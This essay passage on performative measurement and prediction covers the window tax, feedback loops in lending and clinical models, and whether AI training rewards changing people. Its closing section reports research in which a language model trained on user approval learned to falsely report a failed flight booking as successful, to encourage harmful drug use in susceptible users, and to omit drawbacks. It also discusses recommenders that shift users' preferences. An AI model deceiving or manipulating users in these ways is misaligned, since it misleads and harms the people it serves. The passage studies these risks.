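The change in fit also answers part of an objection by the sociologist Healy (2006). In *MacKenzie's Engine*, he pointed out that people produce markets by acting together, so in a weak sense every market is "performed" and the claim is not very interesting. The claim that the fit changed is more specific, and it could have turned out false. The opposite extreme, which MacKenzie calls "crude", is that any formula would have come true if eminent enough people had proposed it. But a trader who used a bad enough formula would have lost money to his rivals.

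### Taxes on windows

Using option prices as a measure made them more accurate for some years, but taxes on windows made the measure less accurate from the start. England introduced a window tax in 1696 and kept it until 1851. Members of Parliament later explained that it was meant as a tax on property, with windows standing in for the value of a house. Collectors had to go inside to count hearths for an earlier tax, which people hated, but they could count windows from the street.

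Under the window tax rates of 1747, the occupant of a house with nine windows paid nothing. The occupant of a house with ten paid 6 pence on every window, so the tenth window cost 60 pence, or 5 shillings, a year. The rate for every window rose to 9 pence at fifteen windows and to a shilling at twenty.

The economists Oates and Schwab collected local tax records for *The Window Tax* (2015) to see whether houses clustered just below these thresholds. Their records covered 496 houses for 1747–57, mostly in the market town of Ludlow, and 170 for 1761–65, from Wiltshire and Hampshire. By the later period, Parliament had begun taxing houses with eight or nine windows. The table gives the share of houses in each sample that had the most windows possible before the tax jumped, the share with one window fewer, and the share with one more.

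| Sample and number of windows | One fewer | That number | One more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1747–57, nine | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 1747–57, fourteen | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1747–57, nineteen | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 1761–65, seven | 5.1% | 27.4% | 2.9% |

Only 3.0 percent of houses in the earlier sample had seven windows. The two samples come from different parts of England, so building styles could explain some of the difference. But they could hardly explain why the peaks in window counts come exactly where the window tax rose, which is the pattern to expect from an incentive. When Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds, according to the historian M. Dorothy George.

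Before 1747, people often evaded the window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had gone. An act that year set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without telling the surveyor. Oates and Schwab conclude that the act reduced evasion considerably, so most of the windows missing from their data were probably missing from the houses too.

The government had a better count of windows under the window tax, but the count had become a worse guide to the house. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households to match the Ludlow period. About 22 percent of them chose nine windows under the tax, and three-quarters of those would have had more without it. A collector who saw nine windows could no longer tell a modest house from a larger one with some of its windows bricked up.

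In the simulation, the tax lowered the average number of windows only from 16.2 to 14.1, and big houses still had more windows than small ones. But the number of windows was a poor measure of size even before the tax. Adam Smith noted that a country house renting for £10 a year might have more windows than a London house renting for £500. The tax made the measure worse, especially near the thresholds.

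The window tax also did harm that did not appear in the revenue. A household that gave up its tenth window paid no tax but lost the light and air. Oates and Schwab estimate that for households at the thresholds, this extra loss came to 62 percent of the tax they paid. Landlords paid the tax on city tenements, so they could save money by blocking up their tenants' windows. In 1781 a doctor in Carlisle traced an outbreak of typhus that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families lived with almost no ventilation. His medical explanation should be treated with some caution, but doctors generally agreed that the tax was damaging health, and this eventually persuaded Parliament to repeal it.

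The French tax on doors and windows worked on the same principle. Scott says it ended in 1917, while other accounts say 1926. A law of July 1917 abolished the national tax, but departments and communes kept collecting surcharges calculated from it until 1926.

### What separates conforming from gaming

A householder who permanently bricked up his tenth window had a nine-window house, so the collector's record was accurate. He had conformed to the tax category but also gamed the window count as a measure of his wealth. Whether someone is conforming or gaming therefore depends on what the measure is for, as well as on what the person does.

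Whether people change depends on the cost of faking. In 1747, a householder with ten windows could save 5 shillings by boarding one up for the collector's visit and reopening it later. With a fine of 20 shillings, the trick would lose him money on average if his chance of being fined was more than one in four, even if the boards cost nothing. He could then save money only by blocking the window permanently or finding a better trick.

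Sometimes people cannot change the trait being measured. Oates and Schwab mention the historian Stephen Stigler's account of French conscripts, who had to be at least 1.57 metres tall to serve in the imperial army. The records show too few men just above that height and too many below it. No man could make himself shorter, so the surplus must have come from false measurements.

A larger penalty for not fitting a category gives people more reason to act, but they will still choose between real change and faking by which is easier. Law schools that lost applicants and donations when they fell in the rankings had a strong reason to improve their figures, and reclassifying some students was usually quicker than teaching all of them better. If faking and real change are both harder than bearing the penalty, people stay as they are and accept it, or they resist, as Brazilians did when they had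 to enter their children in a new register before baptism.

If a category only correlates with what officials want to know, it can mislead them even when nobody is faking. The fines of 1747 made the window count more accurate but did not restore its link with the value of a house. With surnames, the category was the very thing officials wanted to know. If a man uses the name Santos in every document and his children inherit it, then Santos is his surname, and by adopting it he has made the register correct.

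Option prices fall in between. Traders can make a pricing formula true for a while by agreeing to trade on it, but an option's final payoff depends on the share price, which their agreement does not determine. Similarly, a land register defines who legally owns a field but only correlates with who farms it, and a family may go on sharing the work and the harvest as before.

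## Predictions that help make themselves true

Option traders brought market prices closer to a formula by trading on it. Economists had long asked whether a forecast can still be right after people have reacted to it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, because any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

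In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, and Herbert Simon argued the same about election forecasts that year. Let P be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(P) be the share she gets once voters have read it. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. Such a forecast must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The difference R(P) − P is zero or above when P = 0, because a vote share can't be less than 0, and zero or below when P = 1, because a vote share can't be more than 1. Since the difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1.

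Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that if a forecast gives a candidate a vote share of P, her actual share is R(P) = 0.40 + 0.2P. A forecast of 40 percent would be wrong, because she would then get 48 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent would be right. If she instead got every vote whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and none otherwise, R would drop from 1 to 0 at P = 0.5, and no forecast could come true.

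The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

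Any of several forecasts can also turn out correct, depending on which one people believe. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to, a forecast of a bank run will come true if everyone believes it, and so will a forecast of no run. The run would confirm the forecast even if the bank had been sound.

### Retraining until the model fits

A predictive model makes a separate forecast for each person, and its owner usually retrains it as new data arrive. The standard theory of machine learning treats the population as fixed while this goes on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, let the population depend on the model instead. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the mix of people and outcomes that results from using model θ. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the model's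 error on a single case z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never provide grounds for replacing it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own use would produce. An engineer can check stability by collecting current data and seeing whether any other model fits them better. Checking optimality is much harder, because it depends on what would happen under models that nobody has tried.

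Lending is a standard example in this field. Suppose a lender charges everyone its lowest interest rate, and 10 percent of borrowers default. It then trains a model to forecast the risk of default and charges more when the forecast is higher, but the higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. For simplicity, suppose all borrowers are alike and their risk of default is 0.10 + 0.5 × forecast. The lender retrains the model after each round of loans.

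| Round | Forecast | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.19375 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At 0.20 the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time. The default rate has doubled since the lender charged everyone its lowest rate, but an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. If the lender's real goal is to be repaid, this is concealed divergence, because the borrowers have conformed to the forecast and checking its accuracy no longer reveals the problem.

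Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population can move, in earth mover's distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. This distance is the least average distance that cases would have to move to turn one population into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best model. The constant β limits how much a change in the data or the parameters can change the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

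In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5. Each retraining therefore halves the distance to 0.20, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.025. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle. In the all-or-nothing example, a forecaster who retrained after each election would alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

A model can converge without producing good outcomes for borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low, but "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. For a forecast f and a default rate r, the average squared error is r(1 − r) + (r − f)². Substituting r = 0.10 + 0.5f reduces this to 0.10 + 0.3f. The error is 0.16 at the stable forecast of 0.20 and 0.10 at a forecast of zero, so the optimal model predicts that nobody will default.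 It is badly calibrated, since 10 percent do, but that is half the default rate under the stable model.

The outcome could be worse for the borrowers. If their risk of default were 0.10 + 0.9 × forecast, the only stable forecast would be 100 percent. Everyone would default, as predicted, and the error would be zero. A lender who cared only about accuracy would therefore have no reason to avoid a forecast that made every borrower default.

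### Why the final data cannot explain the default rate

An analyst who sees only the last round of loans finds that the forecast and actual default rates were both 20 percent. The analyst can't tell from this data whether the borrowers were always this risky or the forecasts made them so.

The earlier rounds can distinguish them. When the forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the default rate rose from 0.15 to 0.175, so each percentage point added to the forecast raised the default rate by half a point. A forecast of zero would therefore have gone with a default rate of 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The third round confirms this, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.1875. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changed between rounds, and a recession that raised defaults by the same amounts would produce the same figures.

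Comparing borrowers within one period avoids this problem but runs into another. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that a lender generally cannot isolate the effect of a forecast if the borrower's characteristics completely determine the forecast. Two borrowers with different forecasts then also differ in some characteristic, such as income or credit history, and either the forecast or that characteristic could explain why one defaulted.

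Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three exceptions, in which a lender that has kept its forecasts can detect their effect on defaults. If the forecasts are partly random, similar borrowers get different ones, and their default rates can be compared. If the model sorts people into a few risk classes, borrowers just either side of a cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults there suggests that the classification caused it. The third exception is when the model is more complex than the process it predicts. For example, if income's direct effect on default were linear but the forecasts followed a curve, the same curve in the defaults would be evidence that the forecasts had caused it. This method depends on knowing that the direct effect is linear. Random forecasts require fewer assumptions, but the researchers note that regulation stops lenders from setting interest rates at random.

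### Learning and steering

A county can make its map accurate by redrawing a footpath or by digging a new one. A firm has the same choice with its predictions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into parts. If the firm now uses model φ, then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

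A firm is learning when it reduces Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's average error on the current population, and steering when it reduces the term in square brackets, which is the change in error that comes from moving the population.

Suppose the lender has settled on a forecast of 0.20 and considers changing it to zero. On its current data, the change would raise the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.20. But once the lender used the new forecast and cut its interest rates, defaults would fall to 10 percent and the error would fall to 0.10. A lender who compared forecasts only on past data would reject the new one.

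A firm can sometimes reduce prediction errors by steering people's behavior when learning more about them would not help. Suppose a person has a 50 percent chance of doing something and nothing more can be known in advance. The best forecast is then 0.5. For a chance p, the lowest expected squared error is p(1 − p), which here is 0.25. If the firm pushes the chance up to 90 percent, the error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Pushing it down to 10 percent reduces the error by the same amount, so a firm that cares only about accuracy has equal reason to push either way, whatever the person would have preferred.

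Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which exaggerated forecasts have lower error than correct ones. Suppose people belong to two equal groups. Members of one do something with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and members of the other with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. The model forecasts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it forecasts 75 and 25 percent, and both forecasts are right. The optimal model has θ = 1/3, so it forecasts about 83 and 17 percent, while the true rates are about 77 and 23 percent. It is overconfident, but its error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its forecasts make outcomes within each group more uniform.

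Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could steer creators by rewarding consistency, which would make their audiences easier to predict, and steer viewers by recommending addictive videos. These examples illustrate what a firm could gain, but they don't show whether developers train AI systems in ways that reward steering.

### How much power a firm has to steer

A small forecaster may have nothing to gain from steering because hardly anyone responds to it. Hardt and colleagues therefore define performative power, the most that a firm can change its participants' behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

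P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the difference between them, and E is the average over chance. Suppose a video site's only options are to make half its viewers watch 20 minutes more a day and the other half 20 minutes less, or to make everyone watch 5 minutes more. Its power over viewing time is then 20 minutes a day, even though the first option leaves total viewing the same.

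The investigator has to choose which actions and behaviour to study and how to measure changes in that behaviour, so a firm can have great power over viewing time and little over votes. By measuring the effect of any one of those actions, the investigator can find a minimum for the firm's power without defining the market or knowing what the firm is trying to achieve.

Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a firm's error by at most 4LP more than ordinary learning does, where P is the firm's performative power and L limits how much the loss can change when the data change by one unit. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. They compare such a firm to a small seller who has to accept the market price. High performative power does not guarantee a gain from steering, because a firm may be able to change people a great deal in ways that make them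 no easier to predict.

They then use a simple market model to see where this power comes from. A firm accepts or rejects people according to their characteristics, and people change those characteristics if acceptance is worth the cost. Suppose a place on a monopoly platform is worth $100 to a video creator. She will spend up to $100 changing her videos to get it, but only up to $30 if another outlet would give her $70 of value. Personalization increases the firm's power. With one standard for everybody, creators who already meet it have no reason to change, and those far below it give up. A firm that can set a separate standard for each creator can get every one of them to spend as much as she is willing to.

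In a version with two competing firms, each has zero performative power. This result depends on strong assumptions. The firms' services are perfect substitutes, and people always choose the better option for them, taking into account the burden of qualifying. Each firm sets a minimum for a single characteristic, and people with more of it are more likely to be good customers. A firm gains as much from accepting a good customer as it loses from accepting a bad one, and never adopts a standard that loses money. Both firms have also settled on the same standard, and neither would gain by changing it alone.

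Under those assumptions, the firms have already undercut each other until any lower standard would lose money. Neither firm can change anybody's behaviour by itself, because if it raised its standard, people would go to the other firm. Real platforms rarely fit these conditions. For example, a person whose friends all use one social network does not regard an empty rival as a perfect substitute.

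People are still affected when each firm has zero power. They put effort into meeting the standard that both firms use, and the firms could move that standard together if they colluded. Hardt and colleagues prove, in a related setting, that as the number of firms grows, the market approaches the stable model that retraining would find.

In the lending example, competition can leave borrowers worse off. Suppose a hundred lenders each serve a random 1 percent of borrowers, and each tries to predict defaults across the whole market. Each would settle on a forecast of about 19.7 percent, because lowering its own forecast would barely change the market's default rate. A monopolist with the same aim would forecast zero and halve defaults. With the stronger response of 0.9, though, the monopolist would drive every borrower into default. Competition removes each lender's power to change the default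 rate, so whether borrowers gain from it depends on whether a monopolist would have raised or lowered that rate.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often check whether a model still discriminates well after they start using it, usually by measuring its AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the conditions under which a model can pass this check while making patients worse off.

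Suppose their hypothetical hospital, which stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When doctors treated everyone, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived six months. The model predicts exactly those rates, and its AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive. As a result, 20 more patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

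Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider two groups of patients. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The policy does harm if it withdraws a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts. If the treatment helps both groups and the policy gives it only to patients with good prospects, the model's AUC will hold steady or rise, regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

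The table gives the meaning of a change in AUC in each case, given that only one group's treatment changes.

| Patients treated under the new policy | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
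| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that relied on the AUC could withdraw a useful model. Suppose it used a model to identify patients at high risk of a heart attack and gave them an effective drug. Their risk would move closer to everyone else's, so the model would be worse at distinguishing who will have a heart attack, and its AUC would fall.

Checking calibration is more useful in the radiotherapy example, because the hospital would notice that only 20 percent of patients with fast tumours now survive, when the model predicted 40 percent. But if the hospital responded by retraining, the new model would correctly predict 20 percent, leaving the hospital, like the lender, with a calibrated model and a worse outcome.

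Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the original model stays calibrated without retraining after it is put into use, using it did not change the outcome it predicts. Calibration before and after means that the same forecast equals both a group's old survival rate and its new one, so the two rates must be equal. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whose survival did not depend on it.

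Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, because survival is not all that matters to a patient. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients' survival, a model that spared them its side effects would be useful, and the hospital in the paper's example had set out to reduce over-treatment.

Their simulations produced harmful models with good discrimination even when treatment effects were moderate, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient records, so the results do not show how often hospitals deploy such models. But the practice they worry about does exist in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid over-treating patients with poor prospects.

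A rule based on predictions can also keep doctors from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies the machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machine later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have been on the machine.

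Doctors can lose the chance to learn whether a prediction was right even when the prediction harms nobody. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did not change whether he died. But his record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so doctors cannot tell from the records which predictions were right.

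### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Other forecasts make themselves less accurate. A hospital may arrange extra care for patients whom a model expects to be readmitted. If the care works, the patients stay well and the forecast turns out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts this with models that predict death and lead doctors to withdraw treatment. A school that helps pupils whom a model expects to drop out also wants the forecast to be wrong.

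Traffic forecasts often turn out wrong because people act on them, though nobody intends this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down a fast country road until it jams. The paper uses this case to distinguish performative prediction from Goodhart's law, since the drivers are not trying to manipulate any measure.

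Whether retraining helps depends on how strongly drivers react. Suppose a forecast of P minutes leads to a journey of 50 − 0.5P minutes, because a shorter forecast attracts more cars. If the first forecast is 20 minutes, retraining changes it to 40, then 30, then 35, and the forecasts eventually settle at 33⅓. If drivers react more strongly and the journey takes 70 − 1.1P minutes, a forecast of 33⅓ would still come true, but retraining moves any other forecast further from it. A first forecast of 30 changes to 37, then 29.3, then 37.8, and the swings keep widening. The sensitivity of 1.1 exceeds γ/β, which is 1 for squared error.

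The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting before the model is next retrained, and that the same model always produces the same population. Drivers may adjust within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn what a lender rewards. If each loan ran for five years, the four rounds in the lending table would take twenty years, and the economy would change in that time. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the next population depends on both the model and the current population, so that people can adapt gradually.

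Fybish and Susnjak point out that when a model decides who gets a loan, later training data include only approved borrowers. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects has no chance to show that they would have repaid.

When researchers study how people react to a predictive model, they often assume that everyone knows the model's rule and responds to it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that conclusions can depend heavily on this assumption. In one such analysis, retraining settles at a stable point under natural conditions if everyone responds strategically, but no stable point exists if even a small share of people do not.

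The largest gap is in the evidence. Testing the theory directly would require deploying many different models on real people and recording how the population changed under each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has built such a data set, which could be very expensive or even unethical to collect. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit scores, they took applicants' details from a real data set but generated their reactions with a formula.

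## Whether AI training rewards changing people

A lender that acts on its forecasts and retrains its model can unintentionally double its borrowers' default rate. If a company trains an AI system to raise some measure of what people do or say, the system may change those people too, and the training may reward it for doing so. Several writers have compared such systems with the states that Scott described.

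*Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, applies Scott's idea of legibility to software. Scott's officials had to make society legible by hand, with surveys and registers. Software now does much of this automatically, and often only other software uses the result, so people's lives can be legible to a machine but not to whoever is supposed to be in charge. Schneier and Raghavan also give examples of people adapting to these systems. Some restaurants call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to match what people type into a mapping app, and podcasters mispronounce words on purpose because listeners' corrections count as engagement. But the podcasters are gaming a measure, and Schneier and Raghavan take such tricks as signs that rigid systems are visibly breaking down, which is nearly the opposite of a society quietly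 coming to match its categories.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, come closer to Scott's worry about reshaping. They argue that machine learning sorts people into categories, like a bureaucracy, but also allocates things among them and adjusts itself, like a market. In their view, it replaces visible feedback loops with invisible ones, and makes outcomes heavily shaped by an algorithm look like people's true wishes. A company could then cite its users' choices as proof that it gives them what they want, even if its system helped form those choices. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, called the idea powerful but thought it should take account of the limits of machine learning.

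The argument that AI systems would change people until a bad measure looked good, and that nobody would correct it, goes further than either comparison. It needs four premises:

1. Developers optimize AI systems on measures that improve when people become more predictable or more approving.
2. These systems have enough influence to change people.
3. People change to fit the model more than they game it or resist it.
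4. The change removes the evidence that overseers would use to correct the measure.

The conclusion doesn't follow if any of the four premises is false, though people could still be harmed. An AI system could change people by accident, just as the French tax on doors and windows damaged rural health even though the treasury gained nothing from the damage. But if training doesn't reward the change, there is less reason to expect it to grow as systems become more capable.

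### Why a predictable user is worth more

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system that selects content to maximize clicks can raise its score not only by learning what users like, but also by making them more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this claim as its first example of an unsafe incentive.

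Suppose a news app shows a user one story a day, either politics or sports, and she clicks only if it suits her mood. If she is equally likely to want either and the app can't predict which, it gets about 50 clicks in 100 days whatever it shows. If she comes to want politics on 90 days out of 100, the app can get 90 clicks by showing politics every day.

A more predictable user doesn't always raise a system's score. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, so she would help a system that developers judge by the accuracy of its forecasts, but not one that they judge by clicks. A system judged by user ratings scores higher when users become easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy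 food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health and support her unhealthy eating. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

### Incentives that training can hide

Even if a system would score higher after its users changed, training may never teach it to change them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision-warning system makes collisions rarer. In the paper, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained.

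This distinction leads to a serious objection to Russell's claim. Suppose the news app adjusts its recommendations each day to get more clicks that day. If a political story today makes the user more interested in politics next month, the extra clicks count in favour of the stories she sees then. Today's story gets no credit for them, so training cannot reward it for changing her tastes.

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of whether learning from one step at a time hides the incentive. In one test, a program forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. When both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasts of zero have an average squared error of 2 a round. If the program keeps forecasting just over 0.5 for one number, its error is about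 1.25 on that number and zero on the other. Training that treats each round separately responds only to the extra 0.25, so it pushes the forecast back towards zero.

In another test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, so a program that learns only from the current round should not cooperate.

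Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the worst-scoring fifth are regularly replaced with copies of the best. Each program still learned from one round at a time, but in large populations the programs often exploited the incentive. Those that happened to have improved their own future conditions scored higher by the next replacement, so they were copied.

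One-step learning sometimes failed even without this selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried a standard method called Q-learning on the game, set to ignore all future rewards. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The program tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before, which raised its score in the current round. The method credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

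They then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people become more interested in whatever topic they see, and that people who like the top story visit more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A recommender can become more accurate by losing the users it predicts badly, which explains part of this change. The researchers had built the drift into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how large it would be in a real audience. Population-based training increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time.

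### Credit for later rounds

Some developers deliberately train recommenders to maximize engagement over many rounds, so a system can be rewarded for changing its users in ways that raise later engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared such recommenders with a one-step recommender on simulated users. They scored the content users chose by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

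| Preferences used for scoring | One-step | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced 31 percent more engagement than one-step training, but users got nothing of value from it as judged by their original preferences. Penalizing departures from the other two sets of preferences during training largely solved this problem. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the long-horizon system without it. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

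The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The simulation's design also favoured Russell's claim, because the researchers made users with certain tastes behave less randomly and chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive.

In a smaller example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them once makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores zero and that the system is otherwise scored by Bob's rating at the time. If it shows him the theories every round, its total is −100 after one round, zero after two and +100 after three. Training therefore favours leaving Bob alone if it covers one round, but converting him if it covers three.

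The result also depends on which of Bob's preferences are used for the rating. Three rounds of conspiracy theories score −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones.

The paper proves that, in a fairly broad class of cases where the change is permanent and leads to higher average ratings, influencing people always produces a higher total rating over a long enough horizon. That horizon can be very long. If Bob rated later showings at only +1, converting him would not raise the total until the 102nd round. Developers also often give later rewards less weight. If each round counted for 5 percent less than the one before, Bob's later ratings could never add up to more than 19, too little to offset the initial −100.

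A short horizon doesn't remove every harmful incentive, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the app some of its users' trust, and only training over a longer period can account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### Language models trained on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most of this training treats each answer as a single step, and that they know of no wide use of feedback on whole conversations. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current methods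 rely heavily on people's immediate judgments of individual answers.

The one-step objection applies to much of how developers train language models on human feedback. Denton and colleagues think this short horizon is dangerous, because answers that please people now may weaken their skills or relationships over time. But if they are right, the harm occurs because training doesn't account for how a user will think next year, which also means it doesn't reward a model for changing how that user will think.

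A model can still gain from changing people within a single step. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can affect their judgment. Carroll and colleagues compare this with scoring the conspiracy theories by Bob's final preferences, which would give even one round +100.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the ratings come from users instead of paid raters. They repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model at first behaved almost entirely acceptably, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to get better ratings. When a flight booking failed, for example, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. In conversations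 resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who would approve, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did this even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

These results are good evidence that training on approval can reward deception and flattery, but weaker evidence that it rewards changing people. The therapy conversations lasted for one reply, and the model only had to recognize which users would welcome bad advice. Another setting comes closer. Its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more of them try it. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The simulated users also started afresh in each conversation, so the experiment could not test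 whether a model gains from changing the same person over months.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to give feedback that better fit an algorithm. Their subjects compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with more points, and others that they prefer the clip with better decisions. After training, subjects' choices closely followed whichever rule they had been taught, although in a new task the training failed for one of the rules, perhaps because it was too tiring. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, much as a statistical office might train its coders to classify occupations consistently without changing anybody's job. Because the researchers chose to change people, the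 experiment does not show that an AI system would learn to do so.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns directly from people's ordinary conversations with a model. It uses their long-term history, but its feedback still comes from their immediate reactions at each turn. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personal models but warns that a system could engage in "preference laundering", gradually moving users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes.

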